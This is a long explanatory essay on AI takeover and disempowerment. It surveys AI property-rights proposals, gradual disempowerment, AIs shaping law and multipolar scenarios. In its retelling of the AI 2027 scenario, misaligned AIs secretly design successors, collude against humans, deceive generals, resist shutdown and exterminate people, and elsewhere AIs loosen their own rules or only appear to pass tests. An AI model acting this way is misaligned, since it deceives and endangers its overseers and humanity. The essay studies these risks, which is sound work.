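Suppose that both sides agree on the 30 per cent but know that it will rise to 80 per cent next year. By then the AIs will expect 70 from war, so humans can hope for no more than 30. Humans would do better to fight this year, when they can expect 60. The AIs could prevent this by promising to leave humans 65 permanently if humans could rely on the promise, but next year the AIs would gain by breaking it. Goldstein expects AI abilities to grow quickly and sometimes in jumps, which makes this kind of war more likely.

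Letting AIs buy computer time is a problem for this scheme, because more computing power can make an AI stronger. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AIs some rights humans have, including privacy and the rights to reproduce and improve themselves. They fear that an AI could use privacy to develop new abilities unseen, and that AIs able to copy themselves freely would soon outnumber humans. They believe the gains from trade would usually outweigh the danger of AIs growing stronger through it. Enforcing the limits would still mean watching what each AI did with the computer time it had lawfully bought.

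Goldstein also worries that humans and AIs might be unable to limit a war once it had begun. Human enemies have sometimes agreed to spare each other's cities or to stop fighting at a river. Such limits need a focal point (or Schelling point) that applies to both sides, but AIs may have no civilians, cities or territory. Goldstein suggests making the two sides more alike, for instance by giving AIs land or letting them become citizens of democratic states.

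A territory for AIs might make a war easier to limit, but it would also divide humans and AIs geographically. Citizenship fits Katja Grace's advice to mix humans and AIs much better than territory does.

### Work worth 10 on land worth 1,000

Trade can keep the peace in the long term only if humans still have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect humans to remain better than AIs at some tasks for a while. After that, their argument relies on comparative advantage. They imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. It could maintain its own computers more efficiently than any human, but computing time spent controlling repair robots is time not spent finding primes. It therefore hires a human to look after the machines and gives her something it can easily produce in return, such as the formula for a vaccine.

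This works only if the human doesn't use up whatever the AI is short of. An AI short of chips can spare the electricity and food that a human worker needs. But if it is short of energy, it will maintain the machines itself, because a human would use more energy to do the same job. Salib and Goldstein write that the AI would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply "and let humans starve in the dark".

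Suppose a person earns 10 a day but occupies land and uses energy with which an AI could earn 1,000 a day. If nobody enforces property rights, leaving her there costs the AI 990 a day, even if it takes all her wages. If AIs are short of chips rather than land and energy, and her land and energy are worth only 2 a day to them, her work is worth 8 a day more than the resources she uses. An AI then has a reason to keep her alive and working, though it could still take anything she owns that she doesn't need for work.

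If the law protects her land, an AI can make money from it without needing her work by renting it from her. Suppose living elsewhere would cost her 90 a day more than she pays now, and she would lose the 10 a day she earns. She gains from any rent above 100 a day, and the AI, which earns 1,000 a day from the site, gains from any rent below that. At a rent of 400 a day, the AI earns 1,000,000 over 1,000 days, pays her 400,000 and keeps 600,000.

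It could also seize the land and pay nothing. Say that if anyone enforces the law against it, the AI loses everything it would have earned there and pays a fine of 500,000. If *p* is the chance of enforcement, seizing the land is worth

1,000,000 − 1,500,000 × *p*.

Renting is better than seizing whenever that is less than 600,000, which means whenever *p* is above about 27 per cent.

| Daily rent | AI's profit from renting | Chance of enforcement that makes renting better than seizing |
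|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900,000 | Above 7 per cent |
| 400 | 600,000 | Above 27 per cent |
| 900 | 100,000 | Above 60 per cent |

Her wages hardly affect her safety, because they only slightly change the lowest rent she will accept. She could be just as safe without a job. The chance that somebody will act against a thief protects her, and she needs that chance to be higher if she bargains for a high rent.

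### Why rich AIs might respect property

Once AIs hold most of the power, human courts can no longer provide that protection by themselves. Matthew Barnett, who has worked on forecasting AI progress, has argued in online discussions since 2024 that AIs would have their own reasons to maintain property law. He expects AIs far more capable than humans to become far richer by lawful means. A violent takeover would then do them some harm and gain them little. He compared the AIs to Jeff Bezos, who has no reason to rob a minimum-wage worker to protect his own position. AIs that are much better than humans at accumulating wealth would also have more to lose if property became less secure.

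Barnett also compared humans to retirees, as Hanson had, and added that AIs grow old too, in the sense that newer ones surpass them. An AI that expects to become obsolete might regard humans as an earlier generation in the same position.

The essay *Consider granting AIs freedom* recommends giving AIs legal rights because this would benefit humans by reducing AIs' incentive to rebel or steal. A companion piece, *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, distinguishes peaceful from violent human disempowerment and questions whether avoiding disempowerment should be the main goal. It treats AIs as possible moral agents whom people could trust to shape the future even if the AIs neither obeyed humans nor focused on human interests. That argument offers little to people who want humans to keep governing.

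Like Kokotajlo, Barnett's critics compared AIs to divided conquerors. They added that the raw material in a city might eventually be worth far more to AIs than its inhabitants' work. One critic disputed Barnett's premise that AIs would get rich by selling their labour. If a company can train another AI to do the same job, competition might keep the first AI's income low, and it would have less property to protect.

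The land example can include Barnett's argument. Suppose nobody will punish the AI for seizing the site, but the seizure slightly weakens everyone's property rights, including the AI's own. The AI would save 400,000 in rent, and its property is worth 10,000,000. If the seizure raises its risk of losing all its property by more than 4 percentage points, it is better off paying the rent. A smaller increase in risk would deter a richer AI.

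But an AI that could seize a thousand such sites would save 400,000,000, forty times everything it owns. Fear of losing its existing property would deter it only if it also expected to lose the land it had seized. Barnett's argument is therefore strongest when humans own little compared with the AIs, which is also when humans have the least influence over anything else.

### Why Alaska is safe

Guive Assadi developed the same line of thought in *The case for AI property rights*, an essay he last revised in January 2026. He asks why the other forty-nine states don't take Alaska's wealth, which he puts at roughly a trillion dollars, excluding federal property. They could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights and would easily win a war. He thinks they don't partly because other Americans care about Alaskans, but mainly because a seizure would make everybody doubt that their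 own property was safe.

People stop working and investing if they expect to lose the results. Assadi's example is War Communism. Between 1918 and 1921, the Bolsheviks nationalised Russian industry without compensation, took grain from peasants and banned private trade. The economy collapsed, and Lenin soon allowed some private trade again. According to Assadi, a group of AIs that robbed humans would risk the same collapse, even if human labour had become worthless and humans lived entirely off what they owned.

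He points out that this separates him from Salib and Goldstein, whose argument depends on AIs continuing to want human labour. He also thinks rights for AIs would give companies a commercial reason to solve alignment. A company could no longer take what its AI earned, so it would have to build one that wanted to repay the cost of its training.

*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes a stronger arrangement in which each AI would own its weights (the numbers that make up its neural network) and the computing resources it needs to exist, and could never give up these rights. The paper predicts that AIs would value this arrangement because it would protect them from each other as well as from humans. It leaves open how to count AIs that can copy themselves, which matters because a system that received new rights with each copy could multiply its claims at will.

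War Communism is weaker evidence than it looks. The Bolsheviks took property from factory owners, shopkeepers and millions of peasants, so almost anyone who owned property had good reason to expect to lose it. AIs that robbed only humans would be more selective. History has closer parallels to that, some of them much less reassuring.

### Hens' eggs and a city of mice

In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, another page in the online supplement to their 2025 book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares respond to the hope that AIs would keep property law for everyone. They first doubt that there will be many AIs that need laws, since one AI might gain a decisive lead, or several might build a joint successor or fuse their minds. They say this is hard to predict, and claim only that a plan relying on AIs having trouble coordinating is unpromising from the start.

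They then grant that many AIs might live under something like the rule of law, but ask why humans should be included. Humans did not respect the property of dodos. They protect some animals, but only as far as human values and tastes favor it, and until fairly recently they often failed to respect the property of people from other cultures. Two AIs could agree not to touch each other's property without a bargain, and that agreement would not require them to recognize that most of the Earth belongs to humans.

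An AI that robbed humans would not necessarily alarm other AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that people who see a farmer take eggs from his hens don't conclude that he is a thief. Likewise, an AI could rob humans and still be scrupulously honest with other AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares think all the AIs would prefer this to a "joint hallucination" in which slow and stupid primates own almost everything.

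Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that AIs could read each other's code. He and Soares add that AIs whose minds are hard to inspect might redesign themselves so that others could easily see that they were honest. An AI that saw another AI rob humans would then learn little from the robbery, because it could check directly whether the robber meant to rob AIs too. This would remove the mechanism that Barnett and Assadi rely on, in which a robbery changes what the robbers expect from one another.

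Yudkowsky and Soares's last example is a city whose laws require its human inhabitants to obey decisions made by mice and to use most of the city's property for the benefit of the mice. The mice are ordinary ones that decide by running across a board marked with the options. Yudkowsky and Soares are confident that humans would soon hold nearly all the real power, because the city starts so far from any stable state, but they do not claim to know when or how the arrangement would end.

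The law gives a hen's eggs some protection, because taking them robs the hen's owner. Humans might similarly be safer if particular AIs had a stake in their property. If one AI rents a woman's land and another has lent her money, anyone who seizes the land also harms those two AIs. The two AIs could still protect their own interests by dividing the land between themselves, so she would be better protected if many AIs had such stakes and found them hard to separate from hers.

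The American hotel owner Leona Helmsley, who died in 2007, left 12 million dollars in trust for her dog. A judge reduced the sum to 2 million, and the rest went to her charitable foundation. The dog lived in comfort until it died, but it kept its money only because humans wanted to honour another human's wishes, and humans decided how much it needed.

A better comparison for Barnett's purposes might be an elderly person with dementia. She can't defend her savings any more than the dog could, but the law protects them, and a guardian who steals them may go to prison. Adults have reason to uphold that law because they can expect to grow old themselves and many have parents they love. AIs might share the first reason if they expect to become obsolete. They would share the second only if people had managed to give them some concern for humans.

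A lecture abstract, the University of Oxford's *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), gives another reason for doubt. People value general rules partly because they forget things, favour their friends and find it hard to coordinate in large numbers. Advanced AIs may not have these weaknesses and so may have less reason to value the rule of law. Assadi's essay partly answers this. Even perfectly rational parties fail to agree when they hide information from each other or cannot bind themselves to keep a promise, and better memory and less favouritism would solve neither problem.

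### A law with an exception

Assadi accepts that property law would not restrain a single AI able to defeat everyone else. He puts the chance of runaway improvement in AI software at only 5 to 10 per cent, because the supply of chips would stay fixed in the meantime and the AIs would have to generate all their own training data. He also doubts that AIs could verify each other's honesty, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves and one of the parties to a jointly built AI might hide a back door in it. If AIs still have to predict each other's behaviour from past conduct, a robbery remains bad news for all of them.

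He also doubts that AIs would treat the boundary between themselves and humans as the natural place for the law to stop. Human organisations mostly leave each other's property alone, even though they differ enormously in sophistication. Amazon has far better lawyers and systems than a man selling ice cream on a beach, but it does not take his cart. However, this comparison understates the risk from AIs, because a government stronger than Amazon protects the ice-cream seller, and he can vote in its elections. A balance of power among AIs would have no such government above it.

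Assadi considers Tasmania the clearest case in which it made sense for the stronger side to take everything. Rising seas had cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years earlier, and its people had lost much of their technology. When British settlers arrived, they found no authority to negotiate with. They killed many Tasmanians in a brief war and moved most of the survivors to a penal settlement. Assadi expects AIs to be more dangerous if they appear suddenly as a separate and far stronger society, and less dangerous if many kinds of AI gradually join human organisations. He discussed the case again with Filan (2026) in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, which also covers sudden jumps in the ability to coordinate.

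The treatment of the Cherokees is a harder case for Assadi's argument. Under President Andrew Jackson, the United States took the lands of the Cherokees and other tribes with which it had made treaties. Assadi argues that this harmed Americans, because other tribes became less willing to trust them and the frontier wars grew worse. That harm came through relations with other tribes. Georgia gave Cherokee land to its white citizens by lottery, and the winners did not conclude that their own farms were now at risk, because everyone understood that the exception applied to the tribes and that the law still protected white citizens.

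An exception that denies one group its rights may still spread to others. Assadi cites the German pastor Martin Niemöller, who at first supported Hitler and did not object to discrimination against Jews. He turned against the regime when it began to persecute Christians with Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. Salib and Goldstein quote a historian's account of the Portuguese Inquisition, which imprisoned rich merchants whom it suspected of secretly practising Judaism and confiscated their wealth. Foreigners who had lent money to a prisoner could not recover it, so they became reluctant to deal with Portuguese merchants of any kind.

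In the United States, the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 denied a jury trial to anyone a slaveholder claimed as an escaped slave. The official who heard the case received ten dollars if he ruled for the slaveholder and five if he did not. Free Black Americans in the northern states, unlike white Americans in the same towns, were in danger because they might have to prove that they were not property to an official with a reason to disbelieve them.

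So an exception in a law mainly weakens protection for those near the boundary. In a world of AIs, those near the boundary would include old systems that newer ones can no longer easily tell from obsolete software, and mixtures of human and machine. They would have good reason to object to an exception for humans, but free Black Americans also had good reason to object to the law and lacked the power to stop it. Whether stronger AIs would object depends on how soon they expect to be near the boundary themselves. An AI that expects newer systems to overtake it within a few years may want a law that protects the weak. An AI that can hand its property and goals to a successor, or stop anyone from building a better AI, has less reason to want one.

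Denying AIs rights would itself divide them from humans. If the law treats every AI as property, AIs with otherwise unrelated goals share a grievance against humans. Assadi notes that slave revolts have often led to indiscriminate killing of free people, as when Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of the French in Haiti in 1804.

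## 2025: how humans could lose power while every rule is kept

Humans might lose their say in how the world is run even if AIs followed property law without making an exception for humans, paid rent for human land, honoured their contracts with humans, and never defected against one another. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and five colleagues, explains how. They also presented it at a machine-learning conference that year as *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

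Kulveit and colleagues described how humans could lose control to AI slowly, without a conspiracy or any AI that seeks power, whereas most accounts involve a sudden betrayal. The computer scientist David Duvenaud, one of those colleagues, argued in an August 2025 podcast interview that this slow loss could happen even if every AI faithfully followed the goals of the people operating it.

### What institutions need from people

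People influence institutions openly by voting and by choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues pointed out that people also have influence because institutions have never been able to work without them. A company has to pay its workers enough to keep them. A government depends largely on taxes on people's earnings, and it relies on soldiers, police officers and clerks who may refuse an order that appals them. Ideas need people to spread them, so a movement that leaves its followers destitute or dead tends to die out.

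AIs that did all this work better and more cheaply would end the dependence on people without anyone having to repeal a right. People could still strike, but a strike by people whose labour nobody buys would cost employers nothing. A government that got its revenue from AI companies would lose little of it if its citizens were poor.

Something like this happened in the Scottish Highlands. Until the mid-eighteenth century, a clan chief's power depended on how many men he could bring to a fight, so he had a reason to keep his land full of tenants. After the defeat of the Jacobite rising in 1746, Parliament abolished the chiefs' private courts and their right to demand military service. The chiefs became ordinary landlords, and over the next century many found they could earn more from sheep than from tenants. They evicted thousands of families, mostly within the law. In 1816 a jury acquitted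 Patrick Sellar, an agent of the Sutherland estate, of charges over deaths that followed his evictions.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a government in the age of AI to a rentier state, which gets most of its income from a resource such as oil. The paper gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is not true of Saudi Arabia, where the state has spent heavily on free health care, schooling and government jobs for its citizens. But Saudis have never elected a national legislature, so they are like the pensioner who lives well in a country where she cannot vote.

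Norway also earns vast sums from oil and is still a democracy, but it had been one for generations before it found the oil in 1969. The paper recommends that governments tax tokens, the small units of text by which companies measure and sell the use of AI, and that they pass the tax while they still need their citizens. These cases give some support to that timing.

### Competition without war

A balance of power stops its members from conquering each other, but it doesn't stop one from outgrowing another. In the online debate about *Gradual Disempowerment*, one participant imagined two companies that each spend 10,000 dollars a month on staff. One pays a human 5,000 dollars and spends the rest on five AI workers. The other buys ten AI workers. The second company gets more work for the same money, so it can cut its prices, win the first company's customers and buy more AI workers. The company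 with the human employee can go bankrupt without either company breaking a law or disliking humans.

Rival governments face a similar choice. A state that lets AIs run its factories and weapons without waiting for human approval may grow faster than one that requires approval. The slower state can then drop the requirement, or keep it and risk becoming too weak to deter its rival. In this respect a balance of power is worse for humans than a singleton that obeyed them, because a singleton would have no rival and could wait while people made up their minds.

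A supporter of the paper described the choice as a contest between two groups, each made up of humans and their AIs. Every week the stronger group survives. The humans in the first group ask their AI to make the group as powerful as possible. The humans in the second ask for the same thing, but only if they are sure to stay in charge. The supporter expected the first group to win and its humans to lose control of it.

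A critic answered that the cautious group's AI could build up power in the same way and let its humans decide only what to do with the resources at the end. It would have to keep them alive in the meantime, but feeding everybody costs only about 1 per cent of world output today, and that share would fall as the economy grew. If the critic is right, people whose AIs are really on their side can stay in charge without spending much. But people also have to check whether their AIs are on their side, and the supporter expected thorough checking to remain expensive, so that groups willing to skip it would pull ahead.

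Losses in one area can also cause losses in another. Companies that profit from replacing people can lobby for laws that make it easier, and they can pay for films, articles and AI companions that present it as progress. Voters who come to believe that AIs should decide things will elect politicians who agree.

### Equal starts and unequal growth

Lawful growth could quickly push humans aside. In an invented example, humans and AIs each start with 100 units of wealth, and nobody steals or cheats. Human wealth grows by 5 per cent a year, while AI wealth grows by 30 per cent because the AIs run more profitable businesses and reinvest nearly everything they earn.

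| Year | Human holdings | AI holdings | Human share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50 per cent |
| 5 | 128 | 371 | 26 per cent |
| 10 | 163 | 1,379 | 11 per cent |
| 15 | 208 | 5,119 | 3.9 per cent |
| 20 | 265 | 19,005 | 1.4 per cent |

After twenty years, humans own more than two and a half times as much as they did at the start. If AIs have also made food, medicine and housing cheaper, people probably live better than ever before, in the comfortable retirement that Hanson promised.

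Humans' share of wealth matters when they can get what they want only by outspending or outvoting others. If humans and AIs each spend a thousandth of their wealth on lobbying, the AIs spend 72 times as much. In a company whose shares were divided in the same proportions as total wealth, humans could have blocked any proposal in year 0, but by year 20 they would lose every vote on which the AIs agreed. Human support could still decide a vote between two blocs of AIs, but only if the blocs were less than 1.4 percentage points apart.

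A falling share can eventually harm welfare too. If AIs want land near power stations, they will bid up its price in line with their own wealth, so a family renting a house there may have to leave even though it is richer than before. A family that owns its house can refuse to sell or demand a very high price.

The growth rates are assumptions, and the 30 per cent rate would have to last for two decades. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted while humans lose power. A long war or a shortage of chips could break the trend.

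But a much smaller gap in growth would also matter. Suppose humans hire AIs to manage their money and earn the same 30 per cent a year as the AIs do, but spend 5 points of it on living expenses while the AIs reinvest everything. The human share of wealth would fall from 50 per cent to 31 per cent in twenty years and to 17 per cent in forty.

### Owners, taxpayers and voters

The most detailed reply, a set of rough notes posted online as *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, asks why AIs would own anything. It accepts that humans will stop earning wages, but argues that if AIs don't earn wages either, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are humans and can have superhuman AIs invest it for them. If AIs do earn wages, people can quickly build more computers and run more AIs, so competition may push AI wages down to the cost of running them. If the wages stay high, humans can tax them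 at more than 50 per cent.

On this view, the 19,005 units in the last row of the table would belong to people. The reply fits present law, but not a world in which AIs have the property rights that Salib, Goldstein and Assadi recommend. Those rights are meant to keep the peace, but they would let AIs accumulate wealth without limit, so the human share could shrink.

But not everyone is an owner. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) explains that labour is naturally spread fairly evenly, because nobody can accumulate brains, whereas a small part of the population owns most capital and an even smaller part owns AI companies. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts this too. Its author guesses that all humans could lose power even with alignment solved, but considers this about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power among a few people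 or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. People who own no shares could still lose power through that concentration.

Kulveit replied in the comments that property rights and taxes both depend on a state to enforce them, so people who live on capital need the state more than wage earners do. Another commenter explained that someone who loses her savings can keep working, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve.

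Kulveit also doubted that people who kept formal power would keep real power. He gave the example of His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority. Its medieval predecessors collected money that the king could spend, but the present king has almost no say over the taxes collected in his name. A company could similarly go on earning money in the name of a human owner who no longer decided anything.

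One commenter objected that kings had not lost their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, his son James II lost the throne, and later British kings gave way partly because they had seen what happened to Louis XVI of France. He thought the example looked more like an ordinary violent takeover. He accepted that persuasion had also played a part, since many of the best writers were commoners who argued for giving power to the people, and aristocrats read them. AIs that wrote nearly everything people read might argue for AI rule in the same way. But he thought groups on the humans' side might be able to produce equally engaging work with only 1 per cent of the money, because there is a limit to how engaging anything can be.

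Voting does not depend on wealth. In *How to Count AIs* (2026), Yonathan Arbel and colleagues propose a special kind of company for AI agents and consider the objection that such companies would accumulate resources and hasten human disempowerment. They answer that humans will still be able to vote, elect representatives, regulate AI and redistribute money to people who lose their jobs.

Taxes would change the invented example a great deal. If humans took 10 per cent of the AIs' gains each year and saved it all, they would own about 13 per cent of everything after twenty years, and their share would level off at 12 per cent. At a tax rate of 50 per cent, their share would rise to 59 per cent. If they took 10 per cent and spent it as it arrived, they would have only 2.2 per cent after twenty years. So a moderate tax could preserve a substantial human share if humans saved the money and could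 keep collecting it from AIs that owned more than six times as much as they did.

The Highland tenants show that votes can protect people whose work nobody needs. An 1884 reform gave many of them the vote, and a year later they elected several members of Parliament who campaigned on their behalf. In 1886 Parliament passed a law that protected the small tenants, known as crofters, from eviction and allowed a commission to set fair rents. By then landlords had been clearing tenants off the land for more than a century, and many families had emigrated. The law worked because judges and sheriffs enforced it against the landlords' wishes.

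### Advisers and representatives

People might protect themselves better if they had AIs to warn them of what is coming. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests giving everyone an AI that represents their political interests. According to the paper, it is also hard to see how the heads of a few governments and AI companies could lose power without noticing. They could ask a truthful AI where events were heading, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement.

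Kulveit answered that the leaders of large institutions serve those institutions at least as much as they command them. If a government's AIs are loyal to the government as an institution, its leaders may end up approving decisions they did not make. If the AIs are loyal to the president personally, the country is moving toward dictatorship. Another critic thought that leaders might knowingly accept a bargain in which they stayed rich and powerful for a hundred years and their AIs took over afterwards.

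The notes then make the strongest case they can for the opposing view. In this scenario, about twenty leading AI companies compete in several rival blocs of countries. Their AIs don't seek power, but they use more than 99 per cent of the resources they manage for purposes that humans don't value, and competitors who refuse to use them fall behind. People prefer AIs that flatter them, so developers lose interest in truthful ones. Governments might want to slow down together, but no government can let another's AI inspect its systems without risking its secrets. The author found this story more convincing than expected but still thought it unlikely.

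Readers of another post, *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, were similarly divided. One commenter predicted that people who started out powerful and used their AIs recklessly would pull ahead unless a government or a coalition stopped them. Another thought that representatives could still help, because much of the danger comes from people being unable to leave a society that ignores them, and new technologies might let them live independently in space. Moving there would free them from other people's power, but they would still need the AIs on Earth to leave them alone.

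### When AIs also run the law

The law governs taxes, votes and property. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) considers what would happen if AIs wrote, interpreted and enforced the law while also having to obey it. Noam Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, points out that people have already begun to involve AI in lawmaking. A Brazilian city used it to draft legislation in 2023. The United Arab Emirates has announced plans to do so nationally, and the US Department of Transportation reportedly intends something similar. Some American federal judges have used AI for legal research and drafting opinions.

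Anthropic has gone further with the document it calls a constitution, which guides the behaviour of its AI model Claude. Several Claude models are among its authors, and in many cases they wrote the first draft of the text. Kolt stresses that people invited AI into this role and that no AI schemed to get it.

An AI with influence over the rules that bind it could loosen them. Kolt's example is an AI that drafts lenient regulations on cryptocurrency, or enforces the existing ones weakly, so that AIs can trade online with fewer obstacles. No AI would have to break a rule to do this, so an enforcing majority that punished only lawbreakers would have no reason to step in.

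Kolt also expects a small number of AI models to underlie most of the systems that draft statutes and decide cases. He calls the likely result a "legal monoculture", in which the same biases and mistakes appear everywhere. The separation of powers would then offer little protection. If one model drafted a law, advised the court on its validity and guided the police in applying it, all three branches would give the same answer for the same reason. Models from rival companies might check each other better, but only if governments deliberately used a different one in each branch.

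Even fair laws might become impossible for people to use. AIs could change rules so fast that nobody knew what the law was on a given day, or write judgments that no human could understand. They could demand precautions against more risks than a human could keep track of. Kolt sees early signs of this in online communities of AI agents, whose rules adapt in real time. He argues that such rules are too changeable and too private to count as law, and amount to arbitrary power.

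Police officers and regulators now miss most small offences, which leaves people some room to resist a bad law by breaking it. AIs could detect and penalise every offence, including those by protesters. Someone challenging a law in court might be penalised before a judge heard the case. The governments and companies running the AIs would hold this power until they lost control of them.

Kolt and others therefore study how to build AIs that obey the law. Fear of punishment may not be enough, because humans may be unable to disable an AI more capable than they are, and nobody knows whether threats deter an AI as they deter a person. It would be better to build an AI that regards the law as a standard it ought to meet, as most people do even when nobody is watching. Kolt doubts that researchers can yet tell such an AI from one that has only learned to pass their tests.

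Even a sincerely law-abiding AI would protect humans only as well as the law did, and if AIs help write the law, the argument becomes "dizzyingly circular". Giving AIs legal rights might make this worse. Corporations, which the law also created, have often used their legal standing to shape legislation in their favour.

Kolt expects humans and AIs to shape the law together and wants researchers to find ways to preserve human influence within it. That influence could disappear through sensible reforms, as in this invented example. A country lets AIs decide small claims because human judges have a three-year backlog. Since the AIs work so quickly, it then shortens the time limit for appeals from a month to an hour. People now need an AI to appeal for them, so the courts stop producing documents in ordinary language. Finally, parliament can't amend the rules of procedure without asking the courts'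 AIs what the rules mean. Each reform saves time and money, and most voters approve of it.

Delegation alone does not disempower people, since voters have always left decisions to officials they could dismiss. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing meaningful influence with no realistic way of ever regaining it. The critics of *Gradual Disempowerment* think that people will have time to respond because the process is slow. People can respond only while a human majority can still change the rules and the AIs that run the courts, the police and the tax office carry out the changes. Barnett and Assadi's argument gives AIs a reason to protect human property but not to obey a human vote.

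## 2025 to 2026: scenarios in which rival AIs sign a treaty

An AI that wanted humans to govern would obey a human vote even if nobody threatened or paid it. No developer can yet be sure of building such an AI, but the number of attempts reassures some people, because the more AIs there are, the likelier it seems that at least one will be aligned. Simon Goldstein made this argument before he turned to AI rights. In *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper, he and the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini compared a future in which one superintelligence controls everything with one that many superintelligences share, and tentatively judged the second safer for humans.

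### How many aligned AIs would be enough

Suppose each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned. If one AI defeats all its rivals, there is a 10 per cent chance that it is on the humans' side. If many AIs survive, about a tenth of them will be aligned, so humans will have some powerful AIs on their side. With twenty AIs, the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent.

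As in the earlier example of five AIs, this figure assumes that the chances are independent. But developers train their AIs on much the same text, correct their behaviour in similar ways, read each other's papers and hire each other's staff. If the twenty AIs came from three companies that each used a single method, there would be only three separate attempts, and the chance of at least one aligned AI would be 27 per cent. If all twenty depended on the same method, it would be 10 per cent.

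One aligned AI may also be too few. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein wrote that humanity might survive if a "critical mass" of the AIs were aligned, but they didn't say how many that would take. Whether similarity among the AIs is good or bad for humans depends on that number.

| Aligned AIs that humans need, out of twenty | Chance if each AI succeeds or fails separately | Chance if all succeed or fail together |
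|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 2 | 61 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 3 | 32 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 5 | 4 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 11 | Less than one in a million | 10 per cent |

If humans need only one or two aligned AIs to protect them, they should want developers to use many different alignment methods. If they need five or more, they are better off with a single shared method, because if it works, all twenty AIs will be aligned. The case for variety therefore depends on whether a few aligned AIs can protect humans from the rest.

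Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein wrote that humans might also have influence as members of a coalition, much as small states do. But they warned that if the AIs fought long wars, humans could die as bystanders even if many of the AIs were aligned.

Most of their draft is about whether several AIs would survive at all. They assume that the first AI able to attack its rivals will try to disable them all. It succeeds if it can prepare the attack before the second AI has arrived and prepared a defence. Suppose the second AI arrives 60 days after the first and needs 3 days to prepare. If the attack takes 6 days to prepare, the first AI wins long before its rival exists. If the second AI instead arrives after 15 days and the attack takes 30, the defence still takes 3 days, so it is ready on day 18 and both survive. In one of their illustrations, someone who expects delays of months and attacks within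 days gets at least a 92 per cent chance that a single AI wins.

Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, thinks several AIs are more likely to share power than one is to dominate. He expects extra intelligence to bring diminishing returns, the supply of hardware to limit growth, and no leading developer to pull far ahead of the others. He also points out that a single dominant AI would have to be perfectly aligned on the first attempt.

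In the model, an AI can attack or defend but can't offer its rival a deal. Two scenarios from a nonprofit research group that includes former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo describe what might happen if it could.

### A treaty between two misaligned AIs

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how AI might develop, with two alternative endings. The scenario follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. The group considered 2027 the single most likely year for superhuman AI, but thought it would probably arrive later.

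In the first ending, both countries keep racing. OpenBrain's misaligned AI, Agent-4, secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 wins officials' trust by giving excellent advice. It mostly follows the rules, because humans could still switch it off. By the end of 2027, humans have lost their last plausible chance of controlling their future, although few realise it.

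DeepCent-2, the Chinese AI, does realise it, because Agent-5 is doing what DeepCent-2 would do in its place. The two AIs have somewhat different goals, but they agree to support each other against the humans. Agent-5 is months ahead, so by the reasoning of *The Polarity Problem* it ought to destroy its rival while it can. But in the story, it prefers a slow victory to a risky one, because humans still control nuclear weapons and could stop it.

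Each AI then warns its own country's generals that the other country is building terrifying weapons. The generals give the AIs more control, and both governments create special zones where AIs run the factories. By the end of 2028 these zones produce a million robots a month.

In 2029 the American and Chinese governments agree to stop the arms race. The AIs propose replacing themselves with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which will supposedly want both countries to flourish. International monitors correctly verify that each country replaces its AI. But Consensus-1 pursues a compromise between the old AIs' goals, and neither AI cared about humans.

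For a while, people receive a luxurious basic income, most diseases have cures and poverty has ended. Consensus-1 waits because its chance of success grows as it gathers power. In 2030, when its factories have filled the special zones and large parts of the ocean, it gets permission to build in areas where people live. Within months it finds the people too much of an obstacle. It infects almost everyone with biological weapons, triggers the weapons with a chemical spray and sends drones to kill the survivors.

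The two AIs never fight, and neither dominates the other. The rivalry between their countries helps them, because each government gives its AI weapons out of fear of the other country's AI. Each AI needs its own government's chips, factories and trust until the two merge. In the terms of this report's four outcomes, humans are tolerated without rights for about a year, and then removed.

### Treaties with an aligned AI at the table

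In the other ending of *AI 2027*, the committee that oversees OpenBrain votes six to four to slow down. Researchers shut Agent-4 down and build new AIs whose reasoning they can read. These lead in 2028 to Safer-4, an aligned superintelligence. DeepCent-2 is still misaligned, and it secretly asks Safer-4 what it would get for betraying the Chinese government.

Safer-4 and its American partners are stronger, so Safer-4 gets the rights to most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. For a few per cent more of those resources, DeepCent-2 will let the Americans overthrow the Chinese government. Neither AI trusts the other, so they design Consensus-1 together and make enforcing the treaty its top priority, even if someone later orders it to do otherwise or tries to retrain it. Both countries replace their chips with new ones that can run only this AI. Once most chips on each side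 have been replaced, a government that wanted to break the treaty would have to win a civil war against its own machines. The public sees only an ordinary peace treaty, which is enforced the same way.

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) adds more competitors. Three American companies are within a month of one another, and the misaligned Agent-4 resists when humans try to shut it down. Elaris Labs waits until it has tools for catching misbehaviour before using a technique that would make its AI's reasoning unreadable. The delay puts it behind, but its AI, Elara-3, is aligned.

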